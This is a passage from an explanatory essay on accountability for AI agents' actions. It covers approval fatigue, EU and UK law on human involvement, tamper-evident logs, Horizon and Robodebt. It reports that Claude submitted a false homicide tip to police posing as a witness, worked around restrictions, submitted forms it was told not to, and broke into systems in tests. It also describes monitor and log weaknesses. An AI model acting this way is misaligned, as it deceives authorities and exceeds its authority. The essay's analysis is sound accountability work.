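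Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks for permission before it changes files or runs many kinds of command. In *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests and warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most requests from a programming agent are harmless and deserve approval, so the 93% figure alone does not prove fatigue. The formula for refusal rates applies here too, and Anthropic's figure gives only r.

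Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), suggests that as users gain experience, they move from checking each step beforehand to watching for trouble. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Watching for trouble may be sensible for code, which a programmer can usually restore to an earlier version, but it is a poor way to supervise payments, because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

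Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by having a second model judge most requests. This check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user had authorised. A tired person may well miss more. But when the second model allows an action, no person has approved that specific action, and its authority comes from the user's earlier decision to turn the feature on.

### What the law counts as human involvement

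Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article does not apply if a person really made the decision. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, but even then people usually keep the right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the result.

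A company could therefore try to escape the rule by adding an employee who signs everything. To prevent this, guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018 require oversight to be meaningful and not "a token gesture", by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Amsterdam court applied much the same standard to Uber.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered who had made an automated decision in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, case C-634/21. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred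 the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have made a decision.

This approach looks at how much the machine's output determines the result, so an employee's signature is not enough to show that a person made the decision. Low refusal rates are hard to interpret under this approach too. A loan officer who nearly always follows the score may be deferring to it, or may have examined each application and found the score right. The officer's working notes could help show which.

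Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (using personal data to predict or assess someone's characteristics). Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. These rules took effect in February 2026. The Act also allows more automated decisions than before, provided that people can learn about them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest them.

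The Act leaves most of the detail to guidance. The UK regulator's guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act, expects reviewers to play an active part, weigh the system's recommendation alongside other factors, and have the authority to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated. Like the Amsterdam court, the guidance puts the burden on the organisation that claims to have a reviewer.

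Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead regulates the system's design. Providers must build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The July 2026 amendments delayed these requirements too, to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The list doesn't include agents that pay suppliers' invoices.

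Article 14 requires that a person be able to stop a bad decision. A system could therefore satisfy it fully even if nobody used the controls when a particular decision was made. To find out whether the person considered that decision, an investigator would need a record of what they did.

### Approving every action

Some papers on AI agents, including *When Agents Act Unwatched*, therefore call for evidence of oversight for each action. The argument is strongest for agents that take many different actions in one session. An investigator learns nothing about the $48,000 payment from a statement that "staff supervise our purchasing agent", just as the court learned nothing about a particular driver from Uber's description of its risk team.

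The obvious way to meet this demand is to ask a person to approve every action, but that can defeat its own purpose. Suppose the finance director can spend ten minutes a day on approvals. If the agent sends n requests, the director has

600 / n

seconds for each. Fourteen requests leave about 43 seconds each, which is enough to look at an account number. Five hundred requests leave 1.2 seconds, the figure that ProPublica reported for Cigna. Every payment would then have a signed approval record, and the director might take the blame for errors that nobody could have caught at that speed.

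The two positions are compatible if a company separates recording who authorised an action from asking someone to approve it. Software can easily record the authority for every action. For a routine $300 payment, the record can be a standing authorisation and the name of the person who gave it. The company can then ask the director to review only the few payments where their attention could change the outcome, such as large sums or payments to recently changed accounts. The choice of threshold is very important because payments below it get no human attention.

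The design of the request also affects how much attention it gets. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI system's advice, such as having them choose an answer before seeing the system's suggestion. In their experiment, 199 people replaced ingredients to make meals healthier. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

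A company could use the same idea for large payments by hiding the agent's proposed account number until the director types in the number from the last invoice the supplier confirmed. For the $48,000 payment, the two numbers would differ, and the director would have to deal with the mismatch before approving. The typed number would also be evidence that the director, or somebody using the director's login, had looked it up. People wouldn't tolerate this for every $300 invoice, and a director who had to do it hundreds of times a day would soon copy the numbers from a list.

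## Keeping the record complete and safe from alteration

The account number that a director types before approving a payment is good evidence only if nobody can change it later. Most company logs are ordinary files or database tables that an administrator can edit without leaving a trace.

### A chain of three payments

In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which is too laborious to calculate by hand, but a toy version works the same way. Suppose a company logs three payments and gives each one this hash:

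hᵢ = the remainder when (31 × hᵢ₋₁ + amount) is divided by 997

The first entry has no predecessor, so h₀ is 0.

| Entry | Amount | Previous hash stored in the entry | Its own hash | Its own hash if entry 2 says $43,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,800 | 0 | 809 | 809 |
| 2 | $48,000 | 809 | 298 | 283 |
| 3 | $1,200 | 298 | 468 | 3 |

If someone changes the second payment to $43,000, its hash becomes 283. The third entry still contains 298, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. A more careful forger would also update the third entry, making the log consistent again. But the final hash would then be 3 instead of 468, and anyone who had kept a copy of the original final hash could prove that the log had changed.

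The toy formula is easy to cheat because adding $997 to a payment doesn't change its hash. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a record while keeping its SHA-256 hash the same.

The newest entry has the least protection because no later entry contains its hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a recorder for AI agents by trying an edit and a deletion at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, including the last. The hash chain exposed all of them except the edit and deletion of the final entry.

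Digital signatures make forgery harder. If the recorder signs every entry, a forger without its key cannot produce a valid replacement. If the director's phone signs the approvals, even an administrator who controls the recorder could not forge one, although they could still delete it.

### Checking one entry without seeing the others

A supplier in a dispute over one invoice may want proof that a particular entry was in the company's log, but the company will not want to reveal its other payments. A Merkle tree solves this problem by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains:

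```
                root
              /      \
           AB          CD
          /  \        /  \
         A    B      C    D
         |    |      |    |
entry    1    2      3    4
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the supplier entry 3 and the hashes D and AB. The supplier hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get the root. If the result matches a root that the company published earlier, entry 3 was in the log at that time. The supplier never sees entries 1, 2 and 4, but it could still work out a short, predictable entry from its hash by hashing every plausible amount and comparing the results. A careful company therefore adds random characters to each entry before hashing it.

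The proof stays small because doubling the log adds only one hash to it. In tests of PunkGo, the recorder built for *Right to History*, a proof for a log of 10,000 entries needed 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, and took about 19 milliseconds to produce. That time grew with the log because the software loaded every stored hash, and a planned test with 100,000 entries was impractical.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each layer of protection added:

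| Protection | Edits exposed | Deletions exposed | Reordering exposed | Second version of the log exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Hash chain and Merkle tree | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Both, with roots published outside the company | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third row applies only if the attacker leaves the stored tree unchanged. An attacker who controls the whole machine could also rebuild the tree, so the last row is the important one when a company might falsify its own log.

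### Missing entries, false entries and rebuilt logs

A log can pass all these checks and still leave out the payment that matters. If the purchasing agent pays through a script that never contacts the recorder, the remaining entries still form an unbroken chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not try to guarantee completeness.

*Right to History* claims that PunkGo keeps a complete record, but only of actions that agents submit to it and that fall within their permissions and budgets. In one test, PunkGo refused an agent's five attempts to exceed its permissions and recorded none of them. The paper describes this as a deliberate trade-off and says that operators could add such records. Without them, an investigator could not tell this agent from one that had never tried to exceed its permissions.

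PunkGo records what an agent reports about its own work. It checks the report's format but not its accuracy, so a false entry is kept as securely as a true one. If an agent reported a $48,000 payment as $4,800, the company would have a permanent, verifiable record of the wrong amount.

An operator who holds every key can also replace the log. *Right to History* accepts that someone with full control of the computer could stop PunkGo, change the stored events and build a new tree. The paper tested a simpler attack, in which one of five events was changed directly in the database without rebuilding the tree. Checking the events against the old root revealed the change.

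### Giving outsiders part of the record

A company can limit its own power to rewrite a log by regularly sending the root to a timestamping authority, which signs the root and the time together. The authority doesn't see any payments. Once the root is signed, the company can't change the entries under it without detection, but it can still change anything recorded since the last timestamp. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that, at one event per second, this gap lasts about 100 seconds with batches of 100 events and about 17 minutes with batches of 1,000.

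A timestamp shows that a log existed at a certain time, but not that it was the only one. The company could keep one log in which the director approved the $48,000 payment and another in which the director refused, get timestamps for both, and later produce whichever suited it. An independent log holder can prevent this by publishing a single sequence of roots for each company. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, works in a similar way.

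Bindschaedler and colleagues put the roots on a public blockchain, where the first root for each batch counts and a later conflicting one is evidence of misconduct. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself, though fees vary. They argue that only a blockchain lets strangers check a record without agreeing beforehand whom to trust, but accept that a timestamping authority or shared log may be simpler for companies that already have a relationship. The invoice company and its supplier could name either in their contract. A blockchain also would not preserve the entries, so if the company lost them, the root would show that a log had existed but not what it contained.

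Matching receipts are the best remedy for missing and false entries, because they come from somebody else. The bank will have a record of the $48,000 transfer whether or not the company logged it. AP2's signed receipts from sellers and payment processors serve the same purpose. *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for messages between agents. Each agent signs a hash of what it received and a hash of what it produced. If the purchasing agent's output matches the payment sub-agent's input, the purchasing agent's operator cannot later claim that somebody altered the order on the way. This version of the internet draft expired in September 2026.

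| Remedy | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside timestamp | Changes made after the timestamp | A second log with its own timestamps |
| Independent log holder | Later changes and a second version of the log | Entries that were false or missing from the start |
| Matching receipts | Entries that conflict with another party's record, including missing ones | Events that involved no other party |

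The last gap is serious for authorisation because no bank or supplier takes part when a finance director approves a payment, so nobody outside the company has a matching record. A copy of the signed approval on the director's own phone is the closest substitute, and it would protect the director if the company later deleted its copy.

### The Post Office's Horizon records

Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, is the best-known example of a record that led to the wrong people being blamed. It kept the accounts of branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster responsible, and it prosecuted many for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds, as SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) notes.

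In *Bates & others -v- Post Office* (2019), a High Court case brought by 555 subpostmasters, Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects that could create false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had publicly denied. In the older version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as though the subpostmaster had entered it.

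The public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the older system could make errors, while the Post Office still maintained that its data was accurate. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the volume highlights how the misuse of computer evidence affected people.

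Remote access weakened the prosecutions even in branches where Fujitsu had changed nothing. An entry under a subpostmaster's name is strong evidence of what that person did only if nobody else could have made it. Because Fujitsu's staff could also make such entries, prosecutors needed further evidence to rule them out, such as a complete record of every remote change.

A hash chain would have exposed edits to existing entries, provided that Fujitsu could not rebuild the chain, but not a false transaction that a bug or an engineer had added to the log in the normal way. The chain might even have made matters worse, because a prosecutor could have told the jury that nobody had altered the log.

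Separate signing keys would have helped more. If each subpostmaster had held a key that Fujitsu did not have, an engineer's insertion would have lacked the right signature. But a bug that recorded a genuine deposit twice could still have produced two properly signed entries. Someone would have had to compare the branch's log with the customer's receipt or the bank's records to find that error.

### The presumption that computers work

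A change in English law made Horizon's records harder to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer-produced document in a criminal case to prove that the computer was working properly and that nobody had used it improperly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. Since the section was repealed, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

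Mason, in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, explains that the threshold for rebutting the presumption is low in principle, and that after a successful challenge the party relying on the document must prove that it is reliable. Subpostmasters had difficulty finding evidence of a fault because the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the technical records. Baroness Chakrabarti argued in the House of Lords in February 2026 that flaws can be hidden and that a lone defendant cannot look inside the system, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

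Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 but withdrew the amendment. In March she proposed abolishing the presumption and letting courts admit disputed computer evidence only if reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, said that the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure instead. He also reported her account of stricter practice abroad, in which France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too.

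These withdrawals left the presumption in place. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) lists possible rules to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence from computers. Such rules could make prosecutors explain their records more fully, but would not remove the presumption.

Removing the presumption would not fully solve the problem of remote access either. A system that lets engineers insert transactions may be working as designed. Section 69 also covered improper use, but that might not have included an engineer correcting a fault with an employer's permission. A court trying to establish who did something therefore needs to ask whether the computer was working and who else could have created the entry.

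### What the EU AI Act requires companies to log

Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with logs, and all three apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer. Financial institutions keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

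*Right to History*, written in February 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The July 2026 amendments postponed them, along with the oversight requirements in Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Because paying invoices isn't a listed use, the Act would not require the company to log its agent's payments.

The Act does not generally require a log to identify the person who authorised an action. Article 12 requires logs to record events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The closest requirement applies to remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a police database. Their logs must identify the people who verified the results, but verifying a match is different from authorising the search or an arrest.

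The Act also does not require the protections described above. As Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic tamper evidence, so a provider could apparently comply with an ordinary database that its administrators can edit. Regulators may nonetheless be moving towards requiring tamper evidence. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), says that they are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct a system's decisions.

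Disputes can also last much longer than six months. CK's dispute over her phone contract, for example, lasted more than five years. If the companies had kept their logs for only six months, the evidence would have disappeared long before the European Court's judgment.

### Storage, privacy and choosing what to record

Protecting log entries takes little time or storage. The flight recorder added about 48 microseconds to a typical event and used 512 bytes to store it, compared with 272 for an ordinary log. An agent that took 1,000 actions a day would fill about 187 megabytes a year. PunkGo took 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action, mostly for storage, and handled about 400 actions a second. Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly synthetic events but found a similar pattern in 38 events from real coding agents.

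The supporting documents take up much more space than the entries themselves. If each action involved two megabytes of prompts, invoices and replies, the same agent would produce about 730 gigabytes a year. A company can afford to store that much, but it also has to secure the files, make them searchable and eventually delete them.

Bengio and colleagues warn that logs can contain sensitive inputs and become targets for attack. The flight recorder can encrypt each event with a separate key, so a company can give an auditor the keys to three events without revealing the rest of the batch. This protection works only if the auditor cooperates, because a court or regulator that obtains the key for the whole batch can read everything in it.

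Permanent records also conflict with the GDPR right to have personal data erased in some circumstances. Deleting an entry would break the chain. One solution is to keep only encrypted data in the log and destroy the key when somebody has a right to erasure. In the flight recorder, however, software can recalculate an event's key from the batch key, and the batch key from a master secret, so a company that destroyed only the event's key could still recover the data. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data needed in legal claims, so a company may be able to keep an approval record while a dispute is likely.

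Staff also have reason to worry about these logs, because a manager can use records of how long reviewers spent on a page to rank them by speed, much as Cigna's scorecards counted the cases its doctors cleared. Employees who expect this may click through documents to look busy, which makes the evidence less reliable. A company can reduce the problem by allowing access to detailed logs only for investigations, not for performance reviews.

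The company also has to decide what to record before it knows what a dispute will be about, and a missing field can leave a rule impossible to check. The flight recorder has fields for:

- the action the agent proposed
- the policy checks and their results
- any human approval, including the text the approver saw
- the command that ran
- what the command changed
- the documents and other information the agent used
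- the versions of the software
- any delegation from another agent

Bindschaedler and colleagues left out the model's reasoning because it varies between models, it raises privacy concerns and providers' contracts may forbid customers to record it. Bengio and colleagues recommend recording reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. Leaving out these traces does little harm when the aim is to establish authorisation, since a model's account of its reasons cannot show that a director approved anything. But the traces might show that the agent had read the approval policy and ignored it, so a company could reasonably keep them for large payments and delete them sooner than the approvals.

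Well-chosen fields also make a log easier to search. In one simulated attack, a text search for policy checks in an ordinary log returned 79 results, only one of them relevant. A search of the flight recorder's fields returned only relevant entries. The researchers had written both the questions and the incidents, so real investigations would probably go less smoothly.

None of the eight fields records when somebody last changed a supplier's bank account, which would be one of the most useful facts about the $48,000 payment. If the agent had read the supplier's file, the recorder would store a hash of it, but a hash is no use to an investigator unless a copy of that version of the file survives. For important payments, the company should keep the documents as well as their hashes.

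### When several organisations' agents take part

If the company's purchasing agent asks an agent at an outside payment firm to make the transfer, each firm has part of the record. Bengio and colleagues make the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work among the agents, responsible for keeping such records coherent. This is practical because that operator can see the most. But the operator may be a party to a later dispute, and a log that it alone controls would then have the same weakness as Horizon's.

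Separate, linked logs are safer. When the flight recorder logs a delegated action, it includes the limits of the delegated authority and the hash of the request in the other organisation's log. If the company later deleted its request to pay $48,000, the payment firm would still have a hash that matched nothing in the company's log. The hash alone would not prove that the company had sent the request, because the firm could have invented it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore recommend that the company also sign the delegation.

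The two firms also need to agree how long to keep their records and when to disclose them. Otherwise the company could delete the invoice while the payment firm still held its hash.

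## Who answers when there was neither a check nor a record

Two firms that expect a dispute can agree on which records to keep, but an inquiry that starts years later has to rely on records kept for other reasons. The approvals that survive may not match what happened. Investigators faced this problem with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used software to claim back welfare payments between 2015 and 2019.

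### How Robodebt produced a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually cover a much longer period. Robodebt used a method called income averaging, which spread the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose Tom earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. He correctly reported no income while on benefits. His annual income of A$13,000, divided by 26, comes to A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rule), the software concludes that Tom received too much by

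(500 − 100) × 0.5 × 13 = A$2,600

Tom owes nothing. The government invited people like him to correct the figures, but he would have needed payslips or bank statements that might be several years old. If he didn't supply them, the software could use the average, so missing evidence counted against the person least likely to have kept it. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

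### Finding out who approved it

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had legal powers that most investigators lack. It issued 380 formal notices demanding information or documents, and the government produced over 958,000 documents in response, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The Commission also questioned 115 witnesses over 303 hours. Its report runs to more than 990 pages and makes 57 recommendations. A further sealed chapter refers individuals for possible civil or criminal proceedings.

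The approvals themselves took only a few steps:

1. In late 2014, staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the proposed use of averaging did not fit the law.
2. In February 2015, the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, sent a briefing to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister. It mentioned that the law might have to change. Morrison signed it.
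3. In March, officials prepared a proposal for Cabinet. It did not mention averaging and indicated that no new legislation was necessary.
4. Ministers approved the proposal as part of that year's budget.

Robodebt had a standing authorisation, with names and dates, but the authorisation was defective in two ways. First, ministers cannot override a statute by approving a budget item, so they lacked the power to authorise these debts. Second, the proposal they approved left out the feature that made the scheme unlawful. A record of exactly what ministers saw would have made the omission easy to find, but it would not have stopped anyone from writing a misleading proposal.

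The Commission then had to work out what individuals knew. It found that Morrison should have asked why the warning about legislation had disappeared, and that his failure to ask allowed Cabinet to be misled. It also rejected his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. Morrison rejected the findings.

Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, said the proposal omitted averaging because of an oversight. The Commission concluded that she knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Although it had 958,000 documents, it inferred her knowledge from the circumstances, including her seniority and the fact that the promised savings depended on averaging.

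Some later records were never finished. The consultancy PwC reviewed the scheme in 2017 for a large fee but never delivered a final report. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice that the law did not allow this use of averaging, and the department left it as a draft. A draft still proves that officials were warned, but they can more easily treat it as something nobody had to act on.

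The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies. It grouped the Ombudsman with government lawyers, the appeals tribunal and the privacy regulator as checks that might have ended the scheme but "did not or could not". All these checks operated after the software had started issuing debts.

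### What later proceedings decided

Courts dealt with the government's liability long before anyone established who was personally at fault. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was invalid, and the court made orders on that basis. A settlement worth A$1.2 billion followed in 2020. Amato did not have to prove who had authorised Robodebt, because the government could not show that she owed the money.

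Carney (2018), a former member of the appeals tribunal, had also argued in *The New Digital Future for Welfare* that the agency had to prove each debt and could not do so with an average when a person's income varied.

Personal knowledge mattered more for a separate claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires an official to have known that an act was unlawful or to have been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), Justice Murphy approved the settlement and called the scheme a massive failure of public administration. But he distinguished proving that ministers and officials should have known averaging was unreliable from proving that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful.

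The Royal Commission's evidence gave the claimants grounds to return to court. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million. No judge ruled on what the officials had known, but the size of the payment suggests that the evidence greatly strengthened the claim.

Other proceedings concerned individuals. A public service inquiry found in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

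The Royal Commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to audit automated decisions. Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence addressed AI rules more broadly in its final report of November 2026. It made more than 40 recommendations, including a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

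### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Robodebt's software followed a simple formula that people had chosen, but an AI agent can do something that nobody chose in advance, as happened in Philadelphia on 18 July 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given its model Claude Haiku 4.5 the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the city's police ask the public for information about killings.

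Claude filled in and submitted the tip form. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", and named a street it had taken from the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

Anthropic's instructions covered some of this behaviour but not all of it:

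| Action | Status under the instructions |
|---|---|
| Invent a task on a random page and carry it out | Required |
| Submit a form | Not ruled out |
| Enter personal data | Forbidden; Claude left the name and contact fields blank |
| Submit anything "destructive" | Forbidden, without a clear boundary |
| Pose as a witness to a killing | Not mentioned |

Whoever approved the test gave a standing authorisation for a very broad class of actions, with a short list of exceptions. That person did not consciously authorise a false tip, and nobody at Anthropic had the power to authorise one. But the tip broke no instruction clearly enough for software to catch it. A list of permitted actions would have worked better than a list of forbidden ones, because it would have excluded anything its author had not thought of.

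Anthropic attributes most of the incidents it disclosed with this one to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation fits the cases in which Claude got past a fee or a technical limit, but it fits the tip less well, since no restriction prevented Claude from pressing "submit". Anthropic's other comment, that Claude seemed to be producing example content for the task, is more plausible, though the police could not have known that from the form.

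A clearer instruction might not have been enough either. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times Claude submitted the form anyway because it expected another confirmation page. Software that held every submission for review would have stopped both kinds of mistake.

### Why it took 81 days to tell the police

Anthropic had the evidence in its test transcripts all along. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* confirms that date.

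No component checked the submission as it happened, so someone had to read the transcript later to discover it. Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts in July, after its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It reviewed the cybersecurity tests first and the tasks it considered lower-risk, including this one, last.

The scale of the search makes that order understandable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, human reviewers would have needed about 153,000 hours, or some 90 years of full-time work for one person.

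That scan covered many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and Anthropic reported on 9 September finding no other cases as severe as the four break-ins. This isn't evidence that nothing else had gone wrong, because a false tip on a public form could easily be considered less severe than a break-in.

The police also had a record, but their system had marked the notification email as spam, and no officer read it. They found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it. So both organisations stored the evidence for more than two months without knowing what they had.

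The last nine days are harder to justify. Anthropic says it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. But it stopped the automated test on the day it found the tip and added a validation step for future tests, so by then it knew enough to send the police a short provisional warning without waiting for the review to finish. The police called the delay "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) led with their criticism.

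Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of the incidents as minimal and states that the company notified every government agency involved. In Philadelphia, luck had a lot to do with the low impact, because a convincing tip with a name and phone number might have reached a detective.

### Is anyone responsible for what nobody chose?

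Pennsylvania makes it an offence for someone to pretend to give the police information about a crime when they know they have none. A human who typed the same words as Claude would probably have committed this offence. Here it is hard to see who could have, because Claude is not a legal person and no Anthropic employee knew about the tip in July.

Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that learning machines would create many situations like this. He reasoned that we hold people responsible for a machine only if they know how it will behave and can control it, but a learning machine develops rules that its makers did not write and its operators cannot predict. He concluded that such machines will sometimes cause harm for which no one can fairly be blamed, and that society must either accept this or stop using them.

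The second step describes Claude's tip quite well, since no programmer wrote a rule about posing as a witness. The first step is too demanding. A person who throws bricks off a roof is responsible for hitting a pedestrian even if they couldn't predict which one. Anthropic could foresee that a model told to perform invented tasks on random websites, with forms left open to it, would eventually send invented content to somebody real. That is enough to make Anthropic responsible for running the test without a check on submissions, even if nobody could have predicted a murder tip.

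Johnson (2015) similarly argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that a responsibility gap appears only if people choose to build and deploy machines without assigning responsibility for them. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the problem into parts. The two that matter most here are culpability, or who deserves blame, and public accountability, or whether officials can explain and answer for what a system did. A society can close the accountability gap without closing the culpability gap by requiring an organisation to answer for its systems whether or not any individual deserves blame.

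Robodebt gives little support to Matthias's argument, because anyone could predict what dividing by 26 would do. Its responsibility gap came from the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980 and Bovens later applied to large organisations. One official wrote the advice, another drafted the proposal, a minister signed a briefing, Cabinet approved a different document, and engineers built the software. Each could point to somebody else's part. Better records would have helped a great deal with Robodebt, but not with the Philadelphia test, where nobody made a decision that a record could have shown.

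### Blaming the nearest person

When responsibility is hard to trace, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed mistakes by the operators, who failed to notice that a valve had stuck open. But the light on their control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, not whether the valve had closed.

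Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They did charge Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. There was some basis for blaming her, since investigators found that she had been looking at a phone. But they also criticised Uber for a poor safety culture and for doing too little about people's known tendency to stop paying attention to automation.

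Subpostmasters were in this position when Horizon reported false shortfalls. For the $48,000 invoice, the finance manager is the most likely candidate, because the manager's instruction may be the only human act in the trace. The administrator who connected the agent to the bank without a payment check may have contributed more, but setting up an account months earlier leaves a much less noticeable record. An investigator who reads only the trace will therefore tend to overestimate the manager's share of the blame.

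### Holding the organisation responsible

A forum can avoid this by holding the organisation responsible without first finding an individual authoriser. Pettit (2007) argues in *Responsibility Incorporated* that this can be more than a convenient fiction. On this view, an organisation is fit to be held responsible if it faces a significant choice, can understand the reasons for and against each option, and controls which one it takes.

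An example adapted from Pettit shows how an organisation can make a decision that none of its members would make. Suppose three directors must approve a payment, and company policy allows it only if the debt is real, the price is right and the account belongs to the supplier. They vote on each question separately:

| | Debt is real | Price is right | Account is the supplier's | Would pay if deciding alone |
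|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
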